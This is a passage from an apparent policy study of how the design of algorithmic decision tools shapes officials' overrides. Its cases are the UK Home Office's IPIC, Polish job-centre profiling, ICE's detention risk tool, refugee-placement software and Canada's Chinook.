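A caseworker who has read the whole file may still accept a recommendation she thinks is wrong, because rejecting it would take longer or could count against her later. The people who design the screen and run the office largely determine how much effort, time and professional risk an override involves, but laws and guidance usually treat the override as a power that she either has or lacks.

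The effort needed to reject a recommendation matters most when an official is unsure whether it is wrong. An official who is certain that a tool has confused two people will probably fill out a long form to say so, but one who only suspects a mistake has to decide whether to spend ten minutes checking while other cases wait.

### Accepting and rejecting in the British enforcement tool

The British Home Office uses a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend enforcement action against migrants. It first piloted IPIC in 2016, and Eastern Eye dates the program's regular operation from 2019-20. IPIC's six known sets of rules cover work such as preparing people for removal, tracing those who have lost contact, and passing details to other public bodies. One set covers people who must report regularly to an immigration office, and the Home Office has told inspectors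 that the possible actions for this group include "detention on reporting".

Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner’s Office* (2025) gives the most detailed account of how caseworkers use IPIC. The London campaign group obtained the training manuals through freedom of information requests. It was making a complaint, and the Home Office had blacked out much of the manuals, but the group's description of the buttons is specific.

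A manager assigns a group of caseworkers to handle one kind of action. For each person the tool recommends, a caseworker sees information such as barriers to removal, family status and vulnerability, then accepts, rejects or holds the recommendation. She can accept without giving a reason, but to reject she must pick one from a menu, which includes "reason not listed", and she can add an explanation in a box. This is less work than the written explanation that Kapadia described from press reports, but more than accepting.

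In at least four of the six sets of rules, the official then has five days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection. A manager who disagrees with a rejection therefore has 20 days to persuade her to reverse it, while she has only five days to notice that an acceptance was a mistake. There may be an innocent reason, since the office waits for this period to end before acting on an acceptance, and a longer one would delay everything. But a wrongful detention usually does more harm than a delayed one, which is an argument for giving her at least as long to change an acceptance as a rejection.

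According to the manuals, caseworkers' reasons for rejecting recommendations help the department find faults in its rules and data. This is a sensible aim, because a disputed recommendation can reveal a fault that an accepted one would not. But caseworkers give reasons only when they disagree, so rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting it. An internal evaluation found that they chose "not listed" disproportionately often, and recommended changing the menu. Either the menu lacked their real reasons or "not listed" was the quickest option, and in both cases the programmers learned little.

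The same evaluation found that staff accepted more recommendations than under earlier systems. Privacy International cites this as a sign that the department knew about the risk of rubber-stamping. The increase could also mean that the recommendations had improved.

### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office gave its fullest defence of IPIC to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information in Britain. It said that IPIC applies rules, is not trained on data, and only recommends which case a caseworker should move forward next. The department encourages staff to reject any recommendation they think is inappropriate, and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. The ICO accepted this description in its *Decision notice* (2024). But it was deciding whether the department could keep parts of its documents secret, and did not examine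 how carefully caseworkers review recommendations.

Officials told the press that a caseworker must weigh every recommendation on its merits. They declined to comment on whether the design favours acceptance, according to a Guardian report that Asian Lite (2024) republished.

The absence of acceptance targets removes one pressure to accept recommendations, but caseworkers could still have a target for the number of cases they complete. Spending longer on a doubtful case would make that target harder to meet. The manuals tell managers to check frequently that their groups have enough cases to review, and managers can produce reports on all activity over a week, a month or six months.

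IPIC's fixed rules also matter, because staff could dispute a rule more easily than a score that a model had learned from thousands of files. But they would need to know which rule had produced the recommendation, and having fixed rules doesn't shorten the rejection menu.

The department's best point is that accepting a recommendation does not by itself trigger any action, because staff still have to enter the action in the main casework systems. Staff who reject a recommendation also have to update those systems, so that the tool does not suggest the same person again. Both choices therefore involve further work, and the clearest differences between them are the required reason and the time limits. These differences are small, and neither side has shown how much they affect decisions.

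### A form without the right answer

A second Home Office tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, made it much harder for caseworkers to decide that tracking should end. They used it to review migrants who wore GPS ankle tags. It recommended either keeping the tag or moving the person to a handheld tracker, which requires a fingerprint several times a day. Under the training materials, caseworkers were supposed to consider whether tracking was proportionate at all. But Privacy International found that the tool could not recommend ending tracking and produced no form for that outcome. The ready-made text in its forms stated that the tool had already taken proportionality into account.

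Between 22 May and 14 August 2023, the Home Office carried out 1,768 of these quarterly reviews and ended monitoring in 0.9 per cent of them, or about 16 cases. The low figure does not prove that the reviews were bad, because there may have been good grounds for monitoring most of the others. The missing form is a fault however many people should have come off monitoring, because without it caseworkers could not use the ordinary process to record a decision to end monitoring.

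The tool's second check also seems to have worked in only one direction. If a caseworker moved someone from an ankle tag to the lighter device, the checker could return the decision for her to amend, but if she kept the person on the tag, the checker only sent her feedback. A caseworker who wanted to avoid extra work would soon learn that a decision to keep the tag was less likely to be returned.

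The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it saved effort. Privacy International disputes this, citing a letter from May 2024 that refers to an automated recommendation in an individual case.

### Why Polish clerks rarely changed a profile

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to decide what help unemployed people could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the program scored each entry from 0 to 8, according to the report series GISWatch. The total put the person in one of three profiles. One question, about the main obstacle to finding work, had 22 set answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute. HIIG also reports that 2 per cent of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third.

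Clerks could change the program's result but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases, and the program's quality does not explain why they did so rarely. In *Are the Algorithms Misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found that its data were unreliable and that its designers had misapplied a psychometric model. The designers had also fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than to the results of their analyses.

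*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) uses interviews, documents and statistics to examine why clerks who were critical of a program were reluctant to override it. The study found that part of the explanation was missing from the statistics, because some clerks worked around the program without openly correcting it.

A figure for changed profiles counts only the cases in which a clerk altered a result the program had already produced. Suppose a clerk thinks a widower needs training that his likely profile would rule out. She could select another of the 22 obstacles so that the program produces the profile she wants, and the records would show that she agreed with it. Clerks may therefore have used more judgement than the figure suggests. But choosing an obstacle to get a particular profile is a poor substitute for an override, because a supervisor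 cannot check it, a programmer cannot learn from it, and the widower may not know why the next clerk treats him differently.

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, groups the influences on clerks' oversight into those related to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. She argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental limits that make people rely too much on software, and neglected the conditions in which clerks work.

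The policy factors probably included ambiguous policy and electronic surveillance, both of which the 2022 study identifies. If the rules do not make clear when a correction is proper, and a superior can see each one, the safest course is to leave the result alone. The organisational factors included working conditions and local managers, who stood between the national policy and the clerks. A manager who treats corrections as a nuisance can discourage them without forbidding them.

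Professionalism concerns how officials understand their job. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska studied how clerks differed in how they saw their responsibility for the decision. A clerk who feels responsible for the profile has more reason to correct it than one who thinks she is only entering answers. The technology also matters, because it determines what she can see and change. The Polish tool offered fixed answers and turned them into points, so anything about a person that fitted none of the answers could not affect his profile.

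These four types of influence can reinforce each other. Better training might persuade a clerk that the profile is her responsibility, but she would still have the same manager and ten minutes. A case study of one programme is better suited to identifying such pressures than to measuring how much each contributed.

### What supervisors can see afterwards

A tool can change what officials do even when nobody punishes them for disagreeing with it. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 caseworkers in the public employment service of Fribourg, a Swiss canton. Between October 2013 and February 2014, a program forecast how long each of 3,183 jobseekers would be out of work, and the caseworkers saw the forecasts for a randomly chosen half of the jobseekers.

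The service hoped that caseworkers would give more help to people at risk of long unemployment. Caseworkers took the forecasts seriously, but they put more effort into people who already had good prospects. When they saw a forecast of short unemployment, they were more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month, and those jobseekers left unemployment sooner.

Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers wanted to avoid blame. Suppose the program predicts that a waiter will find work in 60 days and a retired soldier in 300. If both are still unemployed after 100 days, a supervisor can ask what went wrong with the waiter, but not with the soldier. Before the forecasts, the caseworker could have said that the waiter was a difficult case. She can no longer use this excuse, so she gives the waiter the extra meeting.

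The data fit this explanation fairly well. When caseworkers saw no forecast, they did not work harder for people they themselves expected to find work quickly, so they weren't simply choosing easy cases. But the economists inferred the fear of blame from this pattern and did not test it by varying what supervisors could see. The program also predicted an outcome rather than recommending an action, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about overrides.

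A formal promise not to penalise officials for rejecting recommendations may be too weak. In a survey of Swiss caseworkers, 23 per cent had written targets linked to a performance index, while 57 per cent had no formal targets but had supervisors who discussed the index results with them. If British offices work similarly, the Home Office's assurance about targets covers only the most visible kind of pressure.

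An official who follows a recommendation can share the blame if the case turns out badly, as Albright suggested about bail judges, and one who rejects it gives up that protection. An agency could weaken this incentive to agree with the tool by assessing officials on what they knew and the reasons they gave, whether or not they followed the recommendation, instead of on how the case turned out. But a prejudiced official can also write plausible reasons, so supervisors would still need to look for patterns across each official's decisions.

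### Changes that offices have tried in part

An agency could ask officials to record their own judgement before they see the tool's recommendation. An official who has already written "no reason to detain" has to change her mind to agree with a recommendation to detain. Without that first step, she only has to let the recommendation stand. The record also shows how often the tool changed her mind and in which direction, which an ordinary override rate doesn't show.

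Before any forecast appeared, the Fribourg caseworkers recorded how long they expected each person to be unemployed. Their estimates averaged about 139 days in the group where the program's forecasts averaged 158. This shows that officials can record a first view in a working office, but not that doing so improves their judgement, because Arni and Körtner tested the effect of seeing the forecast, not of writing down a first view.

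Asking officials for a first judgement before they see the recommendation adds a task to every case, including the many in which nobody disagrees. Officials may also become attached to their first answer and reject good advice. An agency would have to test for both effects, preferably by asking for a first judgement in a random share of cases and comparing the errors with those in the remaining cases.

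Training has more evidence behind it, but it has not eliminated automation bias. In Fribourg, caseworkers' participation in the experiment settled down after a training session in September 2013, which suggests that training can get people to use a system but not that they will use it well. *The Computer Says So* (Schwarzmann, 2024) recommends specialised training for judges and other decision-makers on the effects of these tools, based on a comparison of British, Canadian and American policy rather than a trial.

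Training on a tool's known errors seems more promising than general warnings about bias, because officials learn where to look. The Home Office already collects officials' reasons for rejecting recommendations, so it could tell caseworkers each month which rules had given wrong results and why, for example because a database was slow to show new appeals. This would take few resources, but the lessons would go out of date whenever the rules changed, and staff might stop looking for errors that were not on the list.

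Time may matter more than either. The Danish trial that roughly halved social workers' caseloads shows that a government can protect time if it is willing to pay. The trial did not involve an algorithmic tool, however, so it does not show how many more errors people catch when they have longer. An agency could easily enforce a minimum time on each screen, but officials could just as easily let that time pass without reviewing the case. Limiting how many recommendations a manager may assign an official each day would work better, because an official who finished early could not receive more cases. The agency would then have to hire more people or accept a longer queue.

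### Changes that rest mainly on argument

The simplest way to correct the imbalance between IPIC's accept and reject buttons is to require a reason for both. A caseworker who must write why detention is justified has to look for a fact that supports it, and may find none. None of the British, Polish or Swiss evidence tests this. Staff's use of "not listed" also suggests a clear risk that they will paste in the same sentence every time. At the least, the software should not write the reason for them. The tagging tool did so when it produced a statement that proportionality had been dealt with.

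An agency could instead require no reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation. Both choices would then take the same effort, with no extra time needed, but the person affected would have no explanation to challenge and the programmers would have none to learn from. This approach might suit a recommendation to let someone report online instead of in person, but not one to detain them.

A second reviewer could catch errors the first one missed. If two officials each miss 40 per cent of the tool's errors, and they work independently, both will miss only 16 per cent. But if both see the recommendation first, they may overlook the same errors, in which case the second review will add almost nothing. The second official should therefore judge the case without seeing the recommendation or her colleague's answer.

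This roughly doubles the staff time, so most agencies would have to review only a sample of cases. In the IPIC rules for sharing details with other agencies, officials already spot-check selected cases and can overturn the recommendation. Privacy International objects that there is no evidence these checkers have better training or information than the original caseworker. If only rejected recommendations go to a second reviewer, rejecting one brings a risk of criticism that accepting it does not. The Allegheny screeners still overrode wrong scores when they needed a supervisor's approval, so requiring approval doesn't stop all disagreement, but it may stop people from acting on weaker doubts.

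Agencies can also allow overrides in only one direction. An enforcement office could let caseworkers choose a milder action than the tool recommends but never a harsher one. This would free caseworkers to show mercy and prevent them from adding severity out of prejudice or fear, but it would leave overly lenient recommendations uncorrected. If a tool is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, too harsh in ten and too lenient in the other ten, officials who can only soften its recommendations can correct at most ten of its errors.

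The tagging tool's second check had a similar bias in the other direction, because it made the milder outcome harder to keep. An agency that adopts either arrangement has decided which mistake it would rather make, so neither would suit child protection, where no outcome is clearly the milder one.

### One screen, before and after

Suppose the cook whose permit extension was refused now has to report to an immigration office every two weeks. A tool recommends detaining him at his next visit, and its screen shows no barriers to removal. But last week his lawyer lodged a human rights claim, which prevents his removal for now. The claim is in another database, which the tool has not yet read.

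On the first version of the screen, the officer can accept a recommendation with one click and confirm that she has updated the other systems. To reject it, she has to find the claim, choose "reason not listed", type an explanation, and correct two databases by hand.

The second version first opens his casework record and prompts her to say whether anything prevents his removal, then shows the recommendation. It prompts her for a one-line reason whichever button she presses, and sends her answer to the other databases automatically. The invented times below illustrate how these changes alter the effort involved.

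| Minutes needed | First screen, accept | First screen, reject | Second screen, accept | Second screen, reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the casework record | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Give a reason | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Update other systems | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 9 | 6 | 6 |

Accepting the recommendation saves the officer eight minutes on the first screen but no time on the second, so on the second a slight doubt is enough reason to reject it. She is also more likely to have a doubt there, because she has seen the cook's claim before learning what the tool recommends.

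The second screen takes much more time for officers who have been taking the shortcut. Suppose an officer receives 40 recommendations a day and rejects four. She needs 72 minutes on the first screen and 240 on the second, almost three hours more. But under the IPIC manuals, caseworkers are already supposed to check the other databases before deciding. If she had been doing so every time, the first screen would have taken her 216 minutes, and the second would add only 24. Most of the extra time would therefore go to a review that the office already claims to carry out.

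An office that does not have time to do this for every recommendation could start with detention. If ten of the 40 recommendations are to detain someone, and the official rejects one in ten of each kind, using the second screen only for those ten adds 42 minutes to the original 72. The manager would have to assign her fewer cases to make room for this. If he still expects 40 a day in the original time, she may learn to type "no barriers found" without looking, and the cook's file will then contain a written reason for detaining him that nobody checked.

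## Who decides the values and thresholds built into a tool?

Even with a fair screen, enough time and a manager who welcomes disagreement, the officer deciding whether to detain the cook might have a tool that someone has set never to recommend release. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and detains people for breaking immigration law, has used such a tool. Bovens and Zouridis expected system designers to gain this kind of power, but at ICE the priorities of successive presidents mattered at least as much as the programmers.

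### How the American detention tool worked

ICE introduced its Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) nationwide between November 2012 and January 2013. Officials promised it would make detention more uniform and reserve it for people likely to abscond or endanger others. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed the scoring from more than 1,700 pages of documents, which they obtained only by suing the government.

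An officer first recorded any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy or a serious illness, and the program checked whether the law required detention. It then calculated two scores. The public-safety score came mostly from criminal records, with 2 points for a minor offence, 7 for the most serious, and fewer points for many older convictions. The flight-risk score came mostly from an interview. For example, having a spouse or child who was a US citizen took off 2 points, and having no stable address added 2.

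For most people whom ICE was free to release, the first version turned the two scores into a recommendation as follows. (Bond is money that a detainee pays to get out and can lose if he misses his hearings.)

| | Low danger (0 to 4) | Medium danger (5 to 11) | High danger (12 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low flight risk (−5 or lower) | Release | Supervisor decides | Detain, bond possible |
| Medium flight risk (−4 to 1) | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain, bond possible |
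| High flight risk (2 or more) | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible |

The tool also suggested a bond amount by adding the two scores and multiplying by $1,000. Someone with 12 points for danger and −3 for flight risk would get a suggested bond of $9,000. No study of criminals or absconders could have produced that formula, because setting a dollar amount for each point of risk is a value judgment.

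The officer could record that she disagreed with a recommendation and say why. A supervisor then made the final decision, and had to justify it in writing if he departed from the tool's recommendation. He could look at the facts behind the scores, but did not have to. If the tool left the decision to him, he did not have to write a justification, because he was not overriding anything.

ICE also told supervisors to override the tool where it conflicted with their office's existing policy on detention and bond. This let offices use overrides, which are meant for unusual individual cases, to keep treating whole groups of people as they always had.

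### How the recommendations changed

Suppose ICE meets a roofer after the police charge him with a traffic offence, and he was convicted of another two years ago. The charge and the conviction count for 2 points each, so his public-safety score is 4. He lives with his family (−1), has been at the same address for a year (−1), has a daughter who is a US citizen (−2) and has valid identification (−1), so his flight-risk score is −5. In 2013 the tool would have recommended releasing him.

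In January 2014 ICE lowered the top of the low-danger band from 4 points to 3. This moved the roofer into the medium-danger band, though he had done nothing new, and the tool could no longer recommend his release. ICE also made some lenient changes that month, such as halving the points for petty theft and reducing the severity assigned to illegal re-entry.

Evans and Koulish conclude that ICE changed the scoring to reduce how often supervisors overrode it. Override rates can fall because a tool has become more accurate, or because managers have adjusted it to agree with their staff. A tool adjusted to agree with staff can no longer correct their habits, which was one of the reasons for having it. Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the factors, the weights and the later changes, but received nothing that showed where they came from.

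In February 2015, ICE made a larger change. It replaced nearly all the flight-risk factors with the person's date of entry, which matched the Obama administration's policy of concentrating on recent arrivals. The screen still showed the result as "flight risk", so a supervisor who saw "high" would have taken it as a prediction about whether the person would abscond, when it mostly reflected the government's priorities.

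On 5 June 2017, under President Trump, ICE removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations. The ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said the change was meant to align the tool with an executive order calling for an end to "catch and release". The tool could still refer cases to a supervisor, but ICE cut these referrals by two-thirds. It then recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

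The change happened on a single day, so *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) could compare decisions made just before and just after it. The share of people whom ICE released, with or without bond, fell from about 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. Officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did.

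Automation bias cannot be the whole explanation, because before the change officers overrode well over half of the recommendations to release someone but almost none of the recommendations to detain. Hausman suggests that officers may follow detention recommendations so closely because, unlike judges, they answer to supervisors. He cannot separate the effect of deleting the "release" recommendation from that of changes ICE made to the flight-risk scores at the same time.

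### The New York lawsuit and the tool's present status

In February 2020 two men detained in New York sued ICE, represented by the New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation. They said that ICE's New York office had secretly refused to release almost anyone since mid-2017. Hausman analysed the office's records for them. Among people whom the tool rated low for both danger and flight, 47 per cent had been offered release or bond before 6 June 2017. From then until September 2019, only 12 out of 322 were, or under 4 per cent.

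ICE denied having such a policy. A deputy director of the office said that staff considered each person individually, and that 2,108 of its 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with a conviction or pending criminal charges. That high share could explain a low overall release rate, but it is a weaker explanation for detaining people whom ICE's own tool rated a low danger.

In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, federal judge Alvin Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction on 31 March 2020 requiring ICE to assess each person it arrested for release. The men's lawyers soon returned to court, saying that ICE was still using the altered tool, according to the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*. The two sides settled in 2022, but ICE still maintained that it had never had a no-release policy, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining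 Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022).

The settlement required officers to consider release in every covered case, record their assessment and attend training. In March 2025 the lawyers told the court that these requirements had not worked. By their count, given in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported*, the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025. Joe Biden was president for most of that period, so a change of government had evidently not restored the old practice. A judge later ordered ICE to draw up a compliance plan and extended the monitoring by a day for every day ICE failed to comply, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*.

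By then ICE had a more direct way to reach the same result. In July 2025 it adopted a new reading of the immigration statute that denied bond hearings to people who had entered the country illegally, even if they had lived there for years. CBS News reported that they could be released only if ICE itself chose to "parole" them. A February letter from the Office of Rep. Jayapal (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, says that judges have rejected the policy. It is unclear whether officers still run the RCA in late 2026. Where ICE applies the July 2025 reading, a low score can hardly help, because the person's legal category already determines detention.

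### Is a politically directed tool democratic?

A defender of the 2017 change can point out that voters had just elected a president who promised stricter enforcement. He gave an order, the department carried it out, and officers who disliked it had no mandate to substitute their own policy. The same argument covers Obama's decision to focus on recent arrivals. It would also cover a future president who wanted officers to release more people, and many critics of the RCA would then want the officers to obey. American law does not forbid general rules either. Hellerstein's opinion quotes a Supreme Court ruling that officials who must decide each case individually may still use "reasonable presumptions and generic rules".

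But voters elected Congress too, and Congress passed a law under which ICE "may" detain a person or release him. The Supreme Court has read similar wording as requiring "some level of individualized determination". A president who wants nobody released can ask Congress to change the law. Evans and Koulish go further, arguing that the Constitution permits this kind of detention only to prevent flight or danger, and that using a tool to detain people for other reasons is therefore unlawful. They also want to dismantle immigration detention, but they have published the documents, so readers who disagree with that goal can still check their account of the scoring.

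Elected leaders have a good claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, but no comparable claim to decide how large that risk is. Moving the low-danger limit from 4 points to 3 was a decision about how much risk to accept, and a minister could defend it. But when ICE relabelled recent arrivals as likely to abscond, an officer could no longer tell whether she was disagreeing with a forecast or with the president. Deleting "release" as an option was worse, because the law still allowed release and some people presumably still qualified for it.

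The way ICE made these changes also weakens the democratic defence, because voters can hardly approve or punish a policy they do not know about. It took Evans and Koulish years of requests and litigation to learn how the RCA worked. The July 2025 policy was at least as harsh, but ICE set it out in a memo, and newspapers were reporting it within about a week.

### Employment as the goal of refugee placement

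Annie MOORE and GeoMatch, the tools that recommend where refugees should settle, also depend on a goal that someone chose. Both use past cases to predict how likely a refugee is to find work in each town, given facts such as age, education and language. They then search for the combination of placements with the highest total predicted employment, while keeping each town within its capacity and sending families only to towns with the services they need.

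The developers chose employment partly because they could measure it. American resettlement agencies had to report to the government whether refugees were working 90 days after arriving, but nobody collected comparable figures on whether they were lonely, safe or happy with their children's schools. On this measure, a refugee who takes the first job on offer does better than one who spends the 90 days learning English so that she can work as a nurse.

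A tool that measures employment also involves less visible choices, such as how to count jobs within a family. Suppose a couple each have an independent 50 per cent chance of finding work in a town. Annie MOORE adds the chances and counts one expected job. The Stanford team's original 2018 study of its method used the chance that at least one family member would work, which here is 75 per cent. Annie MOORE's measure gives a family's second job as much weight as its first, while the Stanford measure gives most weight to getting every family one income. Both are mathematically valid, and few resettlement officers would know which one their tool used.

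Families arrive every week, but towns' places have to last the whole year, so if the program gives this week's families all the best places, next month's families cannot have them. The later version of Annie MOORE therefore estimates what each place might be worth to someone who has not yet arrived. In its developers' simulations, it achieved over 98 per cent of the employment possible with perfect foresight, compared with under 90 per cent for methods based mainly on the current week.

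The gains over human placement look large, but they come from simulations on past cases. The Stanford team estimated in a 2018 study that its method would raise refugee employment by roughly 40 to 70 per cent, and Annie MOORE's developers estimated 22 to 38 per cent for theirs. These simulations rely on predictions of how refugees would have fared in towns where they never lived. A trial that placed some families with the tool and others in the usual way would be more convincing. Switzerland announced one in 2018, but simulations appear to remain the main published evidence on employment. There is now little to test in the United States, because President Trump suspended the refugee programme in January 2025.

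### Two families and two towns

Suppose an agency must place a welder's family and a teacher's family, and Northport and Milltown each have room for one family. Each family has one adult looking for work and cousins already in the country.

| | Northport | Milltown |
|---|---|---|
| Welder's chance of a job | 60% | 30% |
| Teacher's chance of a job | 50% | 40% |
| Welder's distance from cousins | 400 km | 20 km |
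| Teacher's distance from cousins | 30 km | 300 km |

Both adults would have a better chance of work in Northport, so the tool has to choose between them. If the welder goes to Northport and the teacher to Milltown, the expected number of jobs is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0. If they swap places, it is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. A tool that maximises employment therefore sends the welder to Northport.

That arrangement leaves the two families a total of 700 km from their cousins. Swapping the families reduces the total to 50 km, so a tool that minimises distance from relatives sends the welder to Milltown. The predictions and arithmetic are the same in both cases, so the different result comes only from the change of goal.

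An agency that cares about both goals must decide how much of one it would give up for the other. The first arrangement offers 0.2 more expected jobs but 650 more kilometres of separation, so it is better only if the agency would accept more than 650 ÷ 0.2 = 3,250 km of separation for one more job. If nobody at the agency has discussed this number, a programmer who needs it for the tool will have to choose it.

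American agencies usually place refugees near close relatives and use the tools mainly for families without such ties. This policy puts family first without anyone having to specify a distance. But someone still had to decide which relatives count as close, and that definition may exclude cousins.

An officer using Annie MOORE can still lock the welder's family into Milltown, which sends the teacher's family to Northport. But she cannot change the tool's objective, so she would have to notice and correct the same problem again next week.

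### How many overrides to allow, and where

Staff who accept a tool's prediction may still override it because they have a different goal. In the homelessness services that Pokharel and colleagues modelled, the rule gives priority to the most vulnerable household, but managers often judge caseworkers by how many households stay housed, which encourages them to choose the household that would benefit most. If vulnerability and benefit are unrelated, the most vulnerable household is also the one that would benefit most half the time when two are competing, and only one time in ten when ten are.

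The point at which an override is worth using, which was 5 points in the earlier example, has a general formula. Let *V*(*t*, *k*) be the total welfare a caseworker can expect from *t* further decisions if she has *k* overrides left. With *t* decisions remaining, including this one, she should override only if the gain is at least

*V*(*t* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*t* − 1, *k* − 1)

A manager can use the same reasoning to see what a limit on overrides would cost.

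Suppose a caseworker has two decisions to make, and each time there is an even chance that overriding the rule would help. In one office, every helpful override adds 10 points of welfare. In another, nine in ten add 2 points and one in ten adds 82, so the average is also 10. If she is allowed two overrides, she can expect to gain 10 points in total in either office. If she is allowed only one, she can expect 7.5 points in the first office and 8.85 in the second, provided she passes up a 2-point gain on the first decision in case the second offers 82.

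A strict limit therefore sacrifices less welfare where a few departures matter enormously and most hardly matter. Where many departures would bring similar gains, caseworkers are repeatedly correcting the same fault, and it would be better to change the rule than to ration the corrections, though Pokharel and colleagues do not prove this last point. They also measure success by total welfare. A legislature that puts the most vulnerable first may have considered and rejected that measure, in which case a caseworker who overrides the rule to increase total welfare would be defying the legislature.

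### Keeping the choices with people who must answer for them

Publishing a tool's goal, weights and thresholds would do most to expose changes like ICE's. Anyone could have seen the low-danger limit move from 4 to 3. ICE kept the tool's results from the people it detained, their lawyers and the immigration judges who reviewed its decisions. American administrative law already provides some of what is needed. Hellerstein explains that an agency must give reasons when it changes a policy, may not abandon one silently, and must invite public comment before it makes certain kinds of rule. Lawyers could argue about whether a new scoring table is a rule that requires public comment, so a statute should say that it is.

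Agencies object that applicants will cheat if they know the scoring, and Canada keeps its visa rules secret partly for this reason. The objection is reasonable for signs of fraud, but other factors, such as having an American daughter or a criminal conviction, are hard to fake or hide. An agency could publish such factors and the thresholds, and keep only its fraud checks secret.

Legislators cannot sensibly debate every point in a scoring table, but they could set the tool's goal, require that it be able to recommend every outcome the law allows, and insist on approving any change to the goal or the range of outcomes. Somebody must then test the software against the statute. Congress had listed the charges that make detention mandatory, but Evans and Koulish found that the RCA wrongly added charges related to domestic violence, which were not on Congress's list. Legislative control will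 not necessarily make a tool more lenient. For several years Congress required ICE to keep a minimum number of detention beds available, which reached 34,000, although it did not require ICE to fill them.

When an agency buys a tool, the contract determines whether the agency can see and change these choices. The company behind COMPAS, the risk score in the *Loomis* case, treated the score's weights as a trade secret. A better contract would let the agency inspect the model, run its own test cases, change the weights and thresholds, and keep every earlier version for comparison. ICE had this kind of control over the RCA and went through 19 versions of it. But moving power from a supplier to an agency leaves the public no better off unless the agency also has to disclose what it changes.

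Frontline staff should help design a tool because they know which facts it will miss. They are less suited to choosing its goal. The RCA became harsher partly because ICE changed it to match more closely what ICE supervisors were already doing. A design team could ask officers whether a stable address is easy to verify, and let someone with public authority decide how much danger justifies detention.

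Consulting outsiders can reveal a tool's faults early, but it helps only if the agency using the tool has to respond. The United Nations refugee agency reviewed an early version of the RCA and warned that it "risks becoming a bureaucratic, tick-box exercise" and seemed weighted towards detention. ICE could carry on without responding. If it had been required to publish such comments with a reasoned reply, ignoring them would at least have been more awkward.

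Nearly all detainees would ask for release, so their preferences cannot set the threshold for detention. The preferences of refugees awaiting placement are much more useful. If the welder said he would rather be near his cousins and the teacher said she mainly wanted work, the agency could send him to Milltown and her to Northport. Both would get what they asked for, and nobody would have to decide how to weigh a job against distance from family. A tool that maximised total employment would have placed them the other way round.

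## How can applicants, courts and auditors check that a person really decided?

A refused applicant usually knows only what the refusal letter says. If she suspects that nobody read her file, she needs evidence from the government's computers, and the government may not have kept it. Canadian judges have faced this problem repeatedly since 2022 because of a program called Chinook.

### What an officer sees in Chinook

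Chinook is a Microsoft Excel tool that the Canadian immigration department, IRCC, piloted in 2018 and launched in 2019. It is separate from the triage system that clears some visitor-visa applicants. It saves officers from clicking through the many slow screens of the department's main case database. One part of Chinook arranges facts about applicants, such as age and marital status, in columns. Another provides ready-made reasons for refusal, which an officer can adapt. Officers can also write themselves temporary notes, and they may see keywords that colleagues have entered to flag a worrying trend or a reason to hurry, such as a wedding.

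IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, denies that Chinook uses AI, recommends decisions or makes reviews less thorough. It reports efficiency gains of 18 to 30 per cent in a December 2020 test, but gives no figures on whether officers missed more information.

Officers can open an applicant's documents while they use the spreadsheet, so the officer in the dressmaker's case could still read the letter that explains the bank deposit. But a letter is harder to fit into a column than a marital status, and inserting a stock sentence about weak finances takes less time than reading the letter.

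### Why the software survives and some refusals do not

The first ruling on Chinook came in *Haghshenas* (2023). An Iranian entrepreneur who had been refused a work permit argued that machine learning had replaced human judgement. As Fasken's *Aye-Aye to AI* explains, the judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the officer's information, although IRCC denies that Chinook uses AI. He held that this was irrelevant, and that to find otherwise "would elevate process over substance". An officer had made the decision, and the court's task was to ask whether it was fair and reasonable.

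But the dispute was about whether the officer had really made the decision. The judge also had little information, according to the Toronto lawyer Pushkar Prehar in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*. Nobody had explained to the court how Chinook worked, and the government had not answered the applicant's claims about it.

The Federal Court's decision in *Raja v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023) shows more plainly how hard it is for an applicant to prove that a tool affected a decision. Afzal Raja, a restaurant owner who wanted to open a Pakistani restaurant in a small Ontario town, argued that Chinook let officers go through files too fast to assess them. The judge replied that Raja was free to show how the tool had made his own case unfair, but had brought no evidence of a connection. The officer had made a plain mistake, writing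 that the company's papers did not list Raja as a director when they did. The judge considered this minor because the refusal had other grounds. An officer working from a condensed view might easily make such a mistake, but so might a tired officer reading the original, and Raja could not find out which had happened.

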